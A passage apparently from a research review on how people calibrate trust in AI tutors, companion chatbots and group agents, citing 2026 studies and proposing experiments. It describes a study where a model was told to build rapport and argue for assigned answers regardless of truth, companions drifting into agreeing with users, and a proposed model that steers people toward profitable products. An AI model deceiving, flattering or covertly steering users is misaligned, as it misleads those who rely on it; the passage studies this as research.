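| Finding from habitats and control rooms | Reasonable prediction | What needs its own experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People trust an assistant less when they see it make many errors | Pupils will trust a tutor less after mistakes they recognise | Whether factual mistakes lower trust in a companion that people use for comfort |
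| People check less when checking delays other work | Pupils with a deadline will check a tutor's answers less | What people could check when the advice is about a friendship |
| An early failure makes people more careful | An early mistake may make pupils check later answers | Whether people excuse the same mistake in an agent they like |
| Higher stakes reduce reliance when people can check well | Before an exam, pupils may compare answers with a textbook | Whether fear of losing a companion acts like other risks |
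| Software can estimate trust from speech | Little, without new training data | Whether kind words express trust, affection or politeness |
| Simulated teammates can keep disagreeing about the same automation | A group may stay divided over an agent | How people react when an agent seems to take sides |

AI tutors are the closest to control-room systems because many of their answers are either right or wrong. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children who already knew something about a topic could better tell whether a chatbot was correct. But pupils go to a tutor for help with what they don't know, so they may miss many of its errors and keep trusting it. The children also judged a chatbot by whether it served its purpose and, especially the younger ones, by its warmth. An experiment that varied only accuracy would not show how either of these affects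 trust.

Companions differ more, because their users want more than correct answers. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who became distressed when a companion's behaviour changed, one of whom told it, "I don't know what changed between us." Such a user could feel betrayed by an update that made the companion more accurate but less affectionate. Some users also came to treat the companion's judgments and advice as reliable, so affection may lead people to rely on it where accuracy matters.

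*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) argues that research on trust in automation captures only part of how people respond to conversational AI, partly because an agent with a memory changes in response to its user. AFIRA, by contrast, behaved the same way whoever used it. A companion that learns to agree with someone may become both more pleasant and less accurate, and an experiment with a fixed error rate can't reproduce that change.

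Recent experiments on social chatbots each cover part of the problem. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people's trust in a chatbot rose after they set its personality and talked to it. The paper warns that human-like qualities also encourage misplaced trust, but a rise in trust ratings alone doesn't show whether the trust was deserved.

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) gave 120 people wrong information through a social chatbot and then corrected it through the same chatbot, an expert chatbot or a web page. People who felt closer to the social chatbot changed their beliefs more, but only when that chatbot made the correction. This suggests that attachment can help repair an error. However, the study compared sources of correction, not error rates. It also did not assign people to feel close to the chatbot, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

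*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) addresses the question more directly. In its first experiment, the researchers told a language model to build rapport and argue for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. The model resembled a salesperson more than a tutor who makes honest mistakes, because its instructions gave it a hidden purpose in addition to its poor accuracy.

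An experiment could separate these factors by giving people a language model to talk to for several weeks. Researchers would vary how often its factual answers were wrong, how warmly it wrote, and whether it sometimes steered people towards products that earned its maker money. They would record both whether people checked its facts and whether they kept coming back, since someone could stop believing what the model said about medicine and still enjoy talking to it.

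Group conversation would need a further version of trust calibration, because an agent can be accurate and still unfair. If four flatmates ask it to divide the chores, it may add up the hours correctly but give one person all the worst jobs. All four would have seen the same performance, but that person would probably disagree with the others about whether to trust it next time.
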